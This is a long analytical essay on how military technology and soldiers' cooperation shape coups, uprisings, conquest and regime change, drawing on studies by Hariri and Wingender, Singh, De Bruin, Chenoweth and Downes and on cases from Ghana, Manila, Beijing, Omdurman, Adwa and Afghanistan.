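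Hariri and Wingender suggest that better weapons make an army more able to take power but also more content, so it has less reason to try, and that these two effects cancel out. They cite the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who advised new democracies to buy their soldiers tanks and planes as "toys" and promised that "new equipment will make them happy". Their explanation is plausible for individual armies, but it would be quite a coincidence if the two effects had been equally strong on average across all those countries and nearly two centuries.

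A simpler explanation, which requires no coincidence, is that the two sides in a coup come from the same armed forces and have much the same equipment. A crowd cannot counter a new tank, but a loyal tank regiment and a disloyal one are as evenly matched as they were with the old model. Modern weapons therefore strengthen the state against civilian crowds without changing the balance within the military. This is the guard problem in its simplest form, and it seems the most likely reason for the result.

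A third possibility comes from Svolik's theory that armies intervene most when the popular threat is moderate. If that is right, better weapons should cause more coups in some countries and fewer in others, and a study that averages over both could easily find no average effect.

Arms purchases could also hide an effect. A president who fears his generals may buy them whatever they ask for, which puts modern weapons in countries where coups are already likely.

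Researchers could test some of these ideas against each other with Powell and Thyne's list of coups, which includes failed attempts. If better weapons make armies both stronger and happier, coup attempts should become rarer but succeed more often. If weapons don't change the balance of power within the military, neither the frequency of attempts nor their success rate should change. Svolik's theory predicts that the effect depends on the initial size of the popular threat.

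The index also doesn't measure who inside the state holds the weapons. Two states with the same weapons get the same score, even if one ruler gives the best tanks to a presidential guard under his son's command and the other gives them to the regular army. If the first arrangement prevents coups and the second invites them, a correlation of zero would be accurate on average but wouldn't describe either country well.

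### What the index leaves out

The 29-weapon version of a state's score leaves out nuclear weapons, warships and missile defences. This matters little for a study of protest, since governments do not use such weapons on crowds.

The exclusion of non-lethal equipment matters more, because governments use armoured personnel carriers, tear gas and surveillance for much of their everyday repression. The East German secret police kept files on millions of people and could often break up an opposition group before it had organised a march. States that buy modern tanks probably tend to buy modern surveillance equipment as well, so some of the effect that the studies attribute to weapons may be due to surveillance.

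The data also omit the number of soldiers. Hariri and Wingender note that the political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo found fewer transitions to democracy in countries with more military personnel per inhabitant. A regime can evidently repress with many soldiers or with good equipment, but nobody has yet worked out how much of one it takes to replace the other.

Most importantly, the index does not measure whether soldiers will use their weapons. Egypt and Syria both had modern tanks and aircraft during the Arab uprisings of 2011. Egypt's army sent tanks into Cairo but did not save Hosni Mubarak, who resigned within three weeks. The Syrian army fought for Bashar al-Assad and used combat helicopters against protesters. Rasler, Thompson and Bou Nassif, in *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath*, describe armies as veto players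 in civilian revolts and argue that protesters alone rarely deserve the credit for a change of regime. If that is right, the average effect of weapons combines cases where soldiers obeyed with cases where they did not, and would be larger if they always obeyed.

### Mass armies and the vote

Weapons might hold back democracy even when governments don't fire them at protesters. A government that needs millions of its people as soldiers and taxpayers has to offer them something, and Hariri and Wingender argue that modern weapons have reduced this need. A tank or an aircraft costs far more than a musket, but it destroys more per dollar and per soldier. Governments can therefore fight with smaller armies and have less reason to trade political rights for conscripts and taxes.

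The argument links two claims, that people got the vote because they fought and that technology made mass armies obsolete. The best evidence for the second is *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, by Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage. But that study is about the size of armies and does not show that fighting won people the vote.

Some countries extended the vote while they were conscripting soldiers. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. Scheve and Stasavage found that countries which raised mass armies in the First World War increased taxes on the rich more than other countries did, which suggests that mass service brought economic concessions as well as political ones.

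The timing of conscription and political reform often doesn't match, though. Britain widened its franchise three times in the nineteenth century without conscription. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it had no mass army and women would not have served in one. Russia adopted universal conscription in 1874 but had no national parliament until after the revolution of 1905.

The theory that mass armies brought democracy also has trouble with Albertus and Menaldo's result. It implies that countries with more soldiers per inhabitant should democratise more often, but Albertus and Menaldo found the reverse. Andreski's point about subordination may reconcile the theory with this result, since firmly subordinate soldiers might be as useful against their fellow citizens as against foreigners. If so, explaining political rights requires knowing whom soldiers obey as well as how many people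 serve.

How people gain rights can differ from how they keep them. The United States ended its draft in 1973 and Germany suspended conscription in 2011, and neither took the vote away from young men afterwards. This is consistent with Hariri and Wingender's argument, which is mainly about countries that had not yet become democracies when the mass army went out of date.

### Arms ahead of the economy

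Western Europe's industrial economy and its weapons developed together. Some firms made both steel and guns, and Henry Bessemer invented his steelmaking process to build stronger artillery. By the time European governments had modern artillery, they also faced industrial workers and a growing middle class who wanted political rights.

Outside Western Europe, modern weapons usually arrived before modern industry. A government could order artillery from Krupp, whereas building a steel industry required engineers, investors, railways and customers. Hariri and Wingender observe that countries centuries behind Western Europe in economic development are often only decades behind in arms, which they call a coercive imbalance. The Journal of Politics Blog's *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness* summarises a comparison of six world regions, in which most countries in every region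 except Western Europe were more advanced in arms than in development.

The full study, *Arms Technology and the Coercive Imbalance Outside Western Europe* (2024), follows countries from 1850 to 2010. Hariri and Wingender found less democracy, more violent repression, and more corrupt and less capable officials where modern weapons reached a society early in its development. Governments in these countries also invested less in censuses and other ways of gathering statistics. This makes sense if censuses mainly help a state find taxpayers and conscripts, since a ruler who can hold power with a small, well-equipped force has less need to count the population.

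However, an imbalance can grow either because weapons arrive or because the economy stalls while the weapons stay the same. Poor countries tend to have weak bureaucracies and less democracy in any case, so an imbalance caused by a stalled economy would be little evidence about the effect of weapons. To try to isolate the changes that came from weapons, Hariri and Wingender use an instrument much like the earlier one, combining the geography of how arms spread with the dates of new inventions. It has the same weakness, because neighbouring countries pass on more than arms.

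Wingender told the University of Copenhagen that revolutionary waves like those of 1848 and 1989 are less likely to succeed today, particularly in regions less developed than Europe, and that growing middle classes in China and Russia may want democracy without being able to get it. South Korea's military government had modern jets and tanks in 1987, when huge protests still forced it to accept direct presidential elections. But the country's economy had grown faster than almost any other in the preceding decades, so its arms may no longer have been far ahead of its development.

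## What coups and uprisings show about soldiers' cooperation

Hariri and Wingender could record which weapons a government had, but not whether its soldiers would fire them. During a coup or an uprising, soldiers have to decide within hours or days whether to obey, change sides or stay in their barracks. Their decisions seem to depend more on what they expect other soldiers to do than on their weapons. It is harder to tell whether those decisions bring regimes down or soldiers only abandon regimes that were falling anyway.

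### A coup as a coordination game

The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed many officers who had lived through coups in Ghana. According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, a review by the historian Danny Orbach (2017), most of them told Singh that they had backed the side they expected to win, for their own sake and their soldiers', and that their political beliefs had little to do with the choice. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Singh rejects two common explanations of why some coups succeed. One treats a coup as a battle that the stronger or more skilful side wins, and the other treats it as an election among officers that the more popular side wins.

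Singh therefore describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). In the invented example below, an officer prefers the government to the plotters, and higher numbers are better for him.

| | Most other officers join the coup | Most other officers stay loyal |
|---|---|---|
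| He joins | 4 | −10 |
| He stays loyal | −10 | 6 |

He does best by matching the others, whatever they do. If *q* is the chance he gives to most of them joining, he joins when

4*q* − 10(1 − *q*) > −10*q* + 6(1 − *q*),

which is when *q* is above about 53 per cent. An officer who prefers the plotters, with the 4 and the 6 swapped, joins when *q* is above about 47 per cent. Their opposite politics make little difference because ending up on the losing side is so costly. If it cost them only 1 instead of 10, the two thresholds would be 58 and 42 per cent, and politics would matter more.

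The plotters' main task is then to make success look certain. This is why they seize the radio station, which Singh thinks they should use to announce that they have already won instead of explaining their cause. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson describes another tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the senior commanders together, tell them that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, each commander sees all the others appear to agree.

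Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. In the German plot of July 1944, many officers at first believed the conspirators' assurances that the whole army had joined them. Support collapsed once the radio announced that Hitler was alive, because both sides assumed soldiers would not follow their generals against him. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre, and some undecided officers began to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard himself.

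Both cases fit the coordination theory better than this criticism suggests. A German officer who despised Hitler still had to consider what other soldiers would do while Hitler was alive. Ideology mattered partly because officers could use it to predict how the others would act. But if so, a ruler's standing with the troops is a military asset, and Singh's claim that ideology does not matter is too strong.

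Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 is a greater problem for Singh's advice. The plotters seized a television station and announced their success. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then addressed the country by mobile phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Singh's theory can explain the failure, since officers had good reason to doubt the announcement, but the case fits less well with his view that street protests rarely stop a coup.

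### Rank, firepower and success

Singh collected 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, of which 238 succeeded, and sorted them by the rank of their leaders. Generals usually lead coups from the top. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels lead those from the middle, and captains, junior officers and enlisted men lead those from the bottom. He found that the chance of success rises with rank.

Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, count 197 of Singh's attempts as coming from the middle or bottom. As an illustration, if a third of those had succeeded and all of Singh's other attempts had come from the top, about 63 per cent of attempts from the top would have succeeded. In their own list of 477 attempts up to 2017, Albrecht and colleagues also found that coups from the top were much more likely to succeed.

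In *Seizing Power*, a review of the book, the analyst Mitchell Sutton (2016) objects that higher rank may just mean more firepower. The objection is reasonable, since a general can order out more troops than a captain can. But Singh describes middle-ranking officers as the ones in charge of the fighting units. If direct control of weapons decided coups, colonels should do better than generals, whose firepower depends on other people's willingness to follow their orders.

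John Chin, who leads a research team that compiles data on coups, reports in allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem Isn't Restricted* (2025) that coups succeed 85 per cent of the time when nobody threatens force, but less than 40 per cent of the time when they escalate into fighting that kills more than 1,000 people. A coup stays peaceful when nobody resists it, so the lack of violence is partly a result of the coup's strength, and the figures do not show that unarmed plotters would do better. Still, it seems that plotters usually win by avoiding a battle. This fits the finding that advanced arms, which both sides in a coup usually have, do not prevent coups.

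Who leads a coup also affects how much it changes. Albrecht and colleagues distinguish coups by members of the political elite, such as defence ministers and chiefs of staff, from coups by officers outside it. A coup by insiders usually changes an autocracy's ruling group but preserves the system. A successful coup by outsiders can end the regime and occasionally leads to democracy. The rank of the officers involved doesn't always show which kind of coup it is. A general took part in Egypt's 1952 coup, but they class it as an outsiders' coup because Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led it. They class Nasser's 1954 move against the same general as an insiders' coup because Nasser by then belonged to the junta.

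### Two coups in Ghana

Jerry Rawlings, a Ghanaian air force officer, was in detention for an earlier coup attempt when soldiers freed him on 4 June 1979. According to Africa Confidential, an air force corporal took him to the broadcasting house, where he called on the junior ranks to mutiny. Later that day the head of the army, General Neville Odartey-Wellington, fought his way into the same building and announced that the coup had failed. He then appealed instead for Rawlings to come and talk, so anyone listening could conclude that the coup had not failed. The general died in the fighting, and the coup succeeded.

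Rawlings soon handed power to an elected president, Hilla Limann, but returned on 31 December 1981 with a small group of soldiers. A January 1982 press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, describes them driving around Burma Camp, the main base in the capital, calling for support. They got little response at first, and shot dead an officer who tried to argue with them. Several hours later, word spread that Rawlings was behind the attempt, and the soldiers in the camp joined it. Troops seized the airport, the army headquarters and the radio station, and Limann's government collapsed without a struggle.

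The rebels could not have defeated the Ghanaian army in a fight, but they did not have to, because most of the army waited during the hours when it could easily have stopped them. Davidson makes the argument general with a hypothetical case in which a tenth of an army seizes the main buildings and silences the senior commanders. The other nine-tenths may prefer the old government but will still accept the new one if none of them knows that the others feel the same way.

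Singh counts both as coups from the bottom, which usually fail, so their success was unusual. Seven of his eight detailed cases also come from Ghana. Orbach objects that this may make conditions in one African country look like a general rule, but Orbach's own examples from Germany and Japan show much the same waiting and guessing.

### Coups since 1950

By the end of 2017, Powell and Thyne's list contained 475 coup attempts since 1950, of which 235 had succeeded. The total has since passed 490, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026). *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) uses the same list and gives 111 successes and what seem to be 112 failures for Africa alone. In August 2026 Powell and Thyne tentatively added an attempt in Niger and announced substantial revisions, so these totals will change.

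Other lists differ more on the total number of attempts than on the success rate. Chin's list starts in 1946 and has 601 attempts, of which 299 succeeded. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois counts 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, plus 281 conspiracies.

About half of all coups succeed, whichever list one uses. The economist Francesco Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, attributes this to when plotters choose to act. They risk execution if they fail, so they wait until their chances are just good enough to justify the danger. A government that became harder to overthrow would then face fewer attempts, but they would succeed about as often as before. If Capozza is right, the success rate is poor evidence of how safe a regime is, and anyone testing whether weapons prevent coups should look mainly at how often officers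 attempt them.

Coups became more frequent in Africa after 2020. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* (2025) lists eleven successful takeovers by December 2025. Mali and Burkina Faso had two each, and Guinea, Chad, Sudan, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau had one each. Five attempts failed, including one in Benin that December. Eleven successes in sixteen attempts is higher than the long-run success rate of one half, but the numbers are small. If each attempt had an even chance, the probability of at least eleven successes would still be about one in ten.

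In Madagascar, the elite unit CAPSAT had helped bring Andry Rajoelina to power in 2009. In October 2025 it joined weeks of mostly peaceful protests against him, and its commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, replaced him. Chin contrasts this with Nepal a month earlier, where violent protests brought down the government while the army stayed in barracks. He calls only Madagascar's case a coup, because soldiers there joined the challenge and took power.

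### Rival forces inside the state

If coups depend on soldiers expecting one another to join, a ruler can try to create soldiers who will not join. Counterbalancing does this by adding other armed forces, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police force, alongside the regular army. Erica De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, compared security forces across countries and studied sixteen cases in detail. She found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist and less by making it harder for the forces to coordinate.

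The payoff table can show why. Suppose the officer commands a presidential guard that the plotters would disband, so joining a successful coup is worth −8 to him instead of 4. He now joins only if he is at least 89 per cent sure that most others will. A few such officers can hold out long enough to make everyone else doubt the plotters' announcement. This resistance depends on at least some officers caring who wins, which limits Singh's theory.

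Counterbalancing can provoke new coup attempts, because regular officers resent the money and status that go to their rivals (De Bruin 2020, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*). The Janissaries reacted the same way when they suspected Osman II and Selim III of building armies to replace them. This resentment may also explain why officers attempt coups with poor odds, which Capozza's plotters would avoid. An officer who expects to lose his position anyway has less reason to wait for a better chance.

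A ruler may still gain from counterbalancing. In an invented example, it raises the yearly chance of a coup attempt from 4 to 6 per cent but cuts the chance that an attempt succeeds from a half to a quarter. The ruler's yearly risk of losing power to a coup falls from 2 per cent to 1.5, while the country's risk of a failed coup, and the fighting and purges that may follow, rises from 2 per cent to 4.5. A reviewer for the PRIO research institute's journal is unimpressed with counterbalancing's ability to prevent coups in the first place.

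Niger has had both a successful coup and a failed one. In July 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who commanded the presidential guard, overthrew the president it was supposed to protect. On 29 August 2026 other soldiers tried to overthrow Tchiani and fought loyal forces across the capital for several hours. Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, writes in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that the rebels included frontline troops from the south-west, where jihadists had inflicted some of the army's heaviest losses. According to ThisDay's *Why Government by Coup d’État is Recidivist in Africa* (2026), elite presidential forces and the Russian-backed Africa Corps defeated the rebels.

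De Bruin also argues that counterbalancing can turn a coup into a civil war, because rival forces have the means and a reason to keep fighting. Sudan's dictator Omar al-Bashir built up a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, partly as a counterweight to his army. In 2019 the two forces removed him together. They have been at war with each other since April 2023, and Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* (2025) puts the deaths in the tens of thousands.

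### Unarmed crowds and armed soldiers

An uprising has no army of its own, so it depends even more on defection, in which soldiers or police refuse orders or change sides. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. About 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

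They explain the difference mainly by the number of participants. More people will join a march than a guerrilla band, and a large crowd is more likely to include soldiers' relatives and neighbours, which makes soldiers less willing to shoot. Campaigns that won over part of the security forces succeeded much more often. But people may also choose peaceful protest where the government already looks weak, which would make nonviolence seem more effective than it is.

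Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, down from about 65 per cent in the 1990s. Violent revolutions did even worse, at about 8 per cent. Chenoweth blames the decline in nonviolent success on smaller crowds, too much reliance on street marches, and governments that have learned how to respond. Better weapons or surveillance may also have contributed, but we cannot conclude that from the decline alone.

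Many of the "nonviolent" campaigns were not entirely peaceful. Kadivar and Ketchley (2018), in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, point out that the statistics count a campaign as violent mainly if it was an armed insurgency with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A campaign with riots, stone-throwing or arson could therefore count as nonviolent. In Egypt in 2011, while television showed peaceful crowds in Tahrir Square, residents elsewhere attacked police stations, which drew police away from the protesters.

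Kadivar and Ketchley also followed 103 non-democracies month by month from 1990 to 2004. A rise of one standard deviation in riots was associated with an 8 per cent higher chance of political liberalisation the next month, compared with 19 per cent for demonstrations. When they put riots and demonstrations into the same model, the effect of riots was no longer statistically significant. Their results are good evidence that riots need not ruin a democracy movement, but not that riots work better than peaceful protest.

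Both sides of this dispute agree that stones and petrol bombs can exhaust the police but cannot defeat an army that is willing to fight.

### Manila and Beijing

In February 1986 the Philippine defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and a senior general, Fidel Ramos, broke with the dictator Ferdinand Marcos after a fraudulent election. They had only a few hundred soldiers in two camps in Manila. The Catholic archbishop asked people to protect them, and huge crowds filled the road outside. Marines with armoured vehicles reached the crowd and stopped. The next day a helicopter unit that had orders to attack the rebels landed in their camp and joined them. A marine colonel with artillery aimed at the camp received repeated orders to fire but kept finding reasons to delay. Marcos left the country on 25 February.

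In Beijing in May 1989, crowds blocked the first troops the Chinese government sent to clear Tiananmen Square, and the soldiers withdrew. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the army's best units, refused to lead his men into the city. The government removed him from command and later imprisoned him. It brought in troops from many parts of the country, and on the night of 3 June they shot their way to the square. Estimates of the dead range from hundreds to several thousand.

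Both governments had far more firepower than they needed. In Manila, other units could see each refusal, which made the next one safer. In Beijing, the leadership isolated Xu's refusal before it could spread, and soldiers from distant provinces had little reason to expect the units beside them to disobey.

### Whether defection causes the fall

Soldiers may desert a regime because it is already collapsing, in which case their defection would be a result of its collapse rather than the cause. Marcos was certainly weak by 1986. He was ill, the economy had shrunk for two years, and the United States was withdrawing its support. His soldiers may have defected because they saw how weak he was.

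China is evidence against the strongest version of this view, that a government's weakness is enough to make soldiers defect. Its government also looked weak in 1989, with high inflation, enormous protests and an open split among its leaders, yet the army obeyed. The speed of events in Manila also suggests that defection had an effect of its own. Over those four days, the number of units that had refused to attack grew, while the economy and the arsenal changed little.

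Two cases cannot settle the question, and statistical studies have not settled it either. A convincing test would need an instrumental variable for soldiers' loyalty, just as neighbours' weapons served as one for arsenals. Shared sect or ethnicity is a candidate, but rulers choose whom to recruit, and those who expect trouble may choose most carefully. Kadivar and Ketchley acknowledge a similar problem with protests, for which nobody has found a good instrumental variable.

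The two explanations are also hard to separate in a coordination game, because a lost war or an empty treasury makes each soldier expect others to leave, and each departure weakens the regime further. In Syria, many thousands of soldiers deserted after 2011, but the units that stayed loyal, with help from Russia and Iran, kept Bashar al-Assad in power. By late 2024 his allies were busy with other wars and his soldiers were badly paid. When rebels attacked that November, much of the army abandoned its posts, and Assad fled within two weeks. His troops left so many working weapons behind that Israel carried out hundreds of air strikes to destroy them.

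## Conquest by better-armed states and the spread of weapons

Assad's regime collapsed when his own soldiers stopped fighting for him. A foreign army with better weapons can destroy even a regime whose soldiers keep fighting, so a military monopoly should matter most in conquest. Conquest has been rare since the Second World War, but before 1914 European states used it to replace governments across much of Asia and Africa. Destroying a regime has usually been easier for conquerors than keeping its replacement in power.

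### Who wins the wars they start

Hariri and Wingender compared the weapons of attackers and their targets in 103 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. They used their index of each side's arsenal in the year before the war, and counted a draw as half a win. Attackers won 70 per cent of the wars. They estimated that attackers with more advanced arms than their target won 89 per cent, and those with less advanced arms won 50 per cent.

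Better-armed states tend to have other advantages, including more people, steel and soldiers. The gap of 39 percentage points shrinks when Hariri and Wingender account for these.

| What the estimate also takes into account | Gap between better-armed and worse-armed attackers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 39 |
| Whether a democracy was fighting an autocracy | 34 |
| Which side had more material resources | 29 |
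| Both of these | 22 |
| Both, plus which side adopted more new weapons during the war | 34 |

Even the smallest of these gaps is large, but Hariri and Wingender leave open whether the weapons caused the victories. Governments choose which wars to start, and a badly armed one will usually attack only if it has some other advantage, such as surprise or a divided enemy. Its 50 per cent success rate is therefore probably higher than it would be in wars it had not chosen, which would make the true effect of weapons larger than the estimate. But well-armed states may also have better officers and more useful allies, which the study does not measure, and that would make the true effect smaller.

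Hariri and Wingender find that attackers won 89 per cent of the time with better arms, 50 per cent with worse arms and 70 per cent overall, which means that attackers had better arms in only about half of the wars. These figures do not support their suggestion that attackers win so often because they tend to be better armed than their targets. The high success rate must come from something else, probably from choosing the time and the opponent. By the same figures, better-armed states won only about half of the wars that worse-armed states started against them.

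A state can also win a war without replacing the loser's regime. Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866, but Emperor Franz Joseph kept the Austrian throne until he died fifty years later. Because the study covers only wars between recognised states, it leaves out most colonial conquests, where the gap in weapons was often much wider.

### Omdurman and Adwa

The Mahdists, a religious movement, had ruled most of Sudan since 1885, when they drove out its Egyptian government. In 1896 Britain sent an army up the Nile under Herbert Kitchener to reconquer the country. On 2 September 1898, about 50,000 Mahdists attacked Kitchener's army across open ground outside Omdurman, their capital. Kitchener had about 26,000 men with modern rifles, artillery, Maxim machine guns and a flotilla of gunboats. More than 10,000 Mahdists and about 50 of Kitchener's men died. The Mahdist ruler escaped, but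 British-led troops killed him the following year, and Britain and Egypt governed Sudan together until 1956.

The Mahdists had thousands of rifles as well as spears and swords. Many of the rifles had been captured from Egyptian armies in the 1880s and were wearing out, and the Mahdists had no foreign supplier who could replace them. The ammunition they made themselves was poor. Kitchener had built a railway across the desert to supply his army.

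Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, spent years buying rifles and artillery from European dealers and governments, including Italy, which had hoped to make him a client ruler. When Italy tried to turn Ethiopia into a protectorate, he marched north with about 100,000 men, most of whom had firearms. On 1 March 1896, near the town of Adwa, they attacked an Italian army of about 17,000. Roughly 6,000 men on the Italian side died and several thousand more became prisoners. Perhaps 4,000 to 7,000 Ethiopians also died. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

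The two battles took place in neighbouring countries less than three years apart, and they suggest that access to modern weapons mattered a great deal. The quality of the soldiers does not easily explain the different outcomes, because in 1889 the Mahdists had fought off a large Ethiopian army and killed its emperor. But the battles also differed in other ways. Menelik's army outnumbered the Italians by more than five to one, while the Mahdists outnumbered Kitchener's army by two to one. The Italian commander, Oreste Baratieri, had also sent his brigades forward at night with poor maps, and they lost touch with each other, so the Ethiopians could beat them separately.

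An army without modern weapons could also win a battle. In January 1879 Zulu soldiers, most of them armed with spears, destroyed a British force at Isandlwana. Britain sent reinforcements, captured the Zulu king by the end of August and broke up his kingdom. Italy could have sent another army to Ethiopia too, but the defeat at Adwa brought down the Italian prime minister, and his successor chose to make peace. With its rifles, Ethiopia had inflicted heavy enough losses that Italian politicians gave up the war.

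### The local soldiers of colonial empires

European empires rarely relied on European soldiers alone. About two-thirds of Kitchener's men at Omdurman were Egyptian or Sudanese, and Sudanese battalions beat back one of the most dangerous attacks there. Roughly 7,000 of the soldiers who fought for Italy at Adwa came from Eritrea and nearby regions.

This dependence gave colonial governments their own version of the guard problem. In early 1857 Britain's East India Company, which governed much of India, had about five Indian soldiers for every British one. Most of its Bengal army mutinied that year, using artillery and training the Company had provided. Britain suppressed the revolt with reinforcements from overseas and with other Indian troops, many of them from the Punjab, which the Company had conquered only eight years earlier. Afterwards the British raised their share of the army to about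 a third and kept nearly all the artillery under British control. They also left about two-fifths of the country under Indian princes, who had their own reasons to support British rule.

Britain's advantage in weapons over Indian civilians was greater in 1946 than in 1857. But in February 1946 thousands of sailors in the Royal Indian Navy mutinied, and British commanders doubted that Indian troops would put down a general revolt. Britain left India the next year, partly because of the mutiny, but also because it was deeply in debt and its new government favoured Indian self-rule.

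### Governments that foreigners install

An invader can also install a new leader and withdraw. Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, compiled the cases of foreign-imposed regime change over the past two centuries. He found that these interventions made civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely in the target country, and did not reduce the chance of later conflict between the two states.

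Downes gives two main reasons. An army that loses its government may fall apart, leaving thousands of armed men free to start an insurgency. The new leader also has to satisfy both the foreign patron and the population, who usually want different things. In the 1860s, for example, Napoleon III of France installed an Austrian archduke, Maximilian, as emperor of Mexico. Maximilian's Mexican opponents executed him in 1867, soon after French troops left. *The regime change temptation in Venezuela* (Downes and O'Rourke, 2025) reports that nearly half of all leaders installed by foreigners later lost power by force.

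Some of these countries might have had civil wars anyway, since foreign powers often intervene where a government is already in trouble. Still, Iraq fits Downes's first explanation closely. In 2003 much of its army scattered instead of surrendering, and former soldiers joined the insurgency against the American occupation. The invading forces reached Baghdad in about three weeks, but more than 150,000 troops could not then control the country.

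West Germany and Japan are the best-known cases of conquered states becoming democracies. Both already had modern industry and experienced officials when the Allies occupied them in 1945. In later cases, according to Harvard's Belfer Center, weak and poor states look like tempting targets but are the least likely to become democracies afterwards. If so, a large military advantage may be a bad sign for the regime that follows, because the countries that are easiest to conquer often lack the institutions a new government needs.

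Methods that avoid an invasion usually fail earlier, before the government falls. O'Rourke studied 64 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and found that support for foreign dissidents toppled the regime in only about a tenth of cases. Threats of force have worked only against very small or defenceless states. As of October 2025, according to Downes and O'Rourke, the United States had never ousted a foreign leader by air power alone. Bombing is meant to provoke a coup or an uprising, but officers are unlikely to turn on their government while fighting a foreign enemy, and civilians cannot easily organise a revolt while sheltering from bombs.

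Two operations in early 2026 removed leaders but left their regimes in place. In January, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Downes suggested at the time, in Defense Priorities' *Trump’s new imperialism recalls a dark period of U.S.-led regime change* (2026), that this might remove the regime's leader more than fully change the regime. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, then replaced him. The American Conservative's *Trump Risks It All on Regime Change Abroad* calls her more cooperative with Washington, so the United States gained something even though the ruling group survived.

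On 28 February, the first day of a joint US-Israeli war against Iran, an Israeli attack killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. One aim of the war was to overthrow the Islamic Republic, but Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him. Jackson (2026) argues in *An Unlearned Lesson* that the war strengthened the hardliners, particularly in the Revolutionary Guards. The attackers could find and kill the head of state, but nobody inside the country was both willing and able to take over from the men who still commanded its soldiers.

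### Afghanistan, 2001 to 2021

In October 2001 the United States attacked the Taliban, the Islamist movement that governed most of Afghanistan and had sheltered al-Qaeda. American aircraft and special forces, working with Afghan militias, drove the Taliban from Kabul in about five weeks and from Kandahar, its last major city, in two months. This was a conquest, although the militias did most of the ground fighting.

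The United States then tried for twenty years to keep a new government in power. The war cost $763 billion and reconstruction another $145 billion, according to *Seventeen Years of Reconstruction Oversight* (2025), the final account from SIGAR, the inspector general that Congress created to oversee reconstruction spending. More than 2,450 American service members died, along with tens of thousands of other people.

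Nearly $90 billion went to the Afghan army and police. According to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), they received more than 600,000 weapons, 80,000 vehicles and 300 aircraft. The Taliban had no air force. But the United States had built the Afghan forces to resemble its own, and they could not operate that way without American help. American aircraft protected them from large defeats, with 7,423 airstrikes in 2019 alone. Foreign contractors maintained the Afghan aircraft, which also had to carry ammunition and food to units that trucks could not reach quickly enough. Afghan soldiers counted on the Americans to make their government pay them.

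In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw from Afghanistan, and it cut back its airstrikes. The contractors who maintained the Afghan air force's aircraft left in May 2021, although planners did not expect the force to manage alone until at least 2030. President Ashraf Ghani kept replacing commanders with loyalists, often from favoured ethnic groups, which weakened trust within the army. As some districts fell or negotiated their surrender, soldiers elsewhere had less reason to keep fighting, much as officers in a coup join the side they expect to win. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021. They took about $7.1 billion worth of American-supplied equipment, according to Defense One (2025).

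The Afghan government's military advantage depended on American support. The United States could supply weapons much more easily than it could provide the mechanics, supply system and confidence needed to use them effectively. It is less clear whether a longer or better-run effort would have worked. SIGAR notes that South Korea took decades to build forces that could sustain themselves, while several former American officials told SIGAR that the goals in Afghanistan may never have been achievable. The Defense Department disputed some of SIGAR's conclusions about the collapse.

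### How long a lead in weapons lasts

Few conquerors have kept a lead in weapons for as long as they wanted to rule. Researchers measure such leads with the adoption lag, the number of years between a weapon's first use by any state and its use by a given state. In 1898, for example, France adopted a field gun whose recoil mechanism let the crew fire again without pushing the gun back into place. Germany adopted its own version in 1904, a lag of six years.

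The share of states that have a new weapon usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. A few states try it first, most others follow quickly once it has proved effective, and the last few take much longer. The curve for Prussia's breech-loading rifle was especially steep. Prussia began issuing the rifle in the 1840s and kept its lead for about twenty years while other governments doubted the rifle's value. It lost that lead within a few years of demonstrating the rifle's effectiveness in the wars of 1864 and 1866.

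In the war of 1870, the French army had a better rifle than the Prussian army, with about twice the range. Prussia and its German allies still won because they had better artillery and mobilised faster. They captured Napoleon III in September, and two days later republicans in Paris declared his regime over. The defeat gave his opponents at home a chance to replace his government, but Prussia did not choose the new one.

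More expensive weapons have spread less completely. Fifty years after their first use, early tanks and first-generation jet fighters had still not reached every state. Hariri and Wingender suggest that small countries often relied on allies or a remote location instead. Armed drones are newer, and it is too soon to know whether nearly every state will have them.

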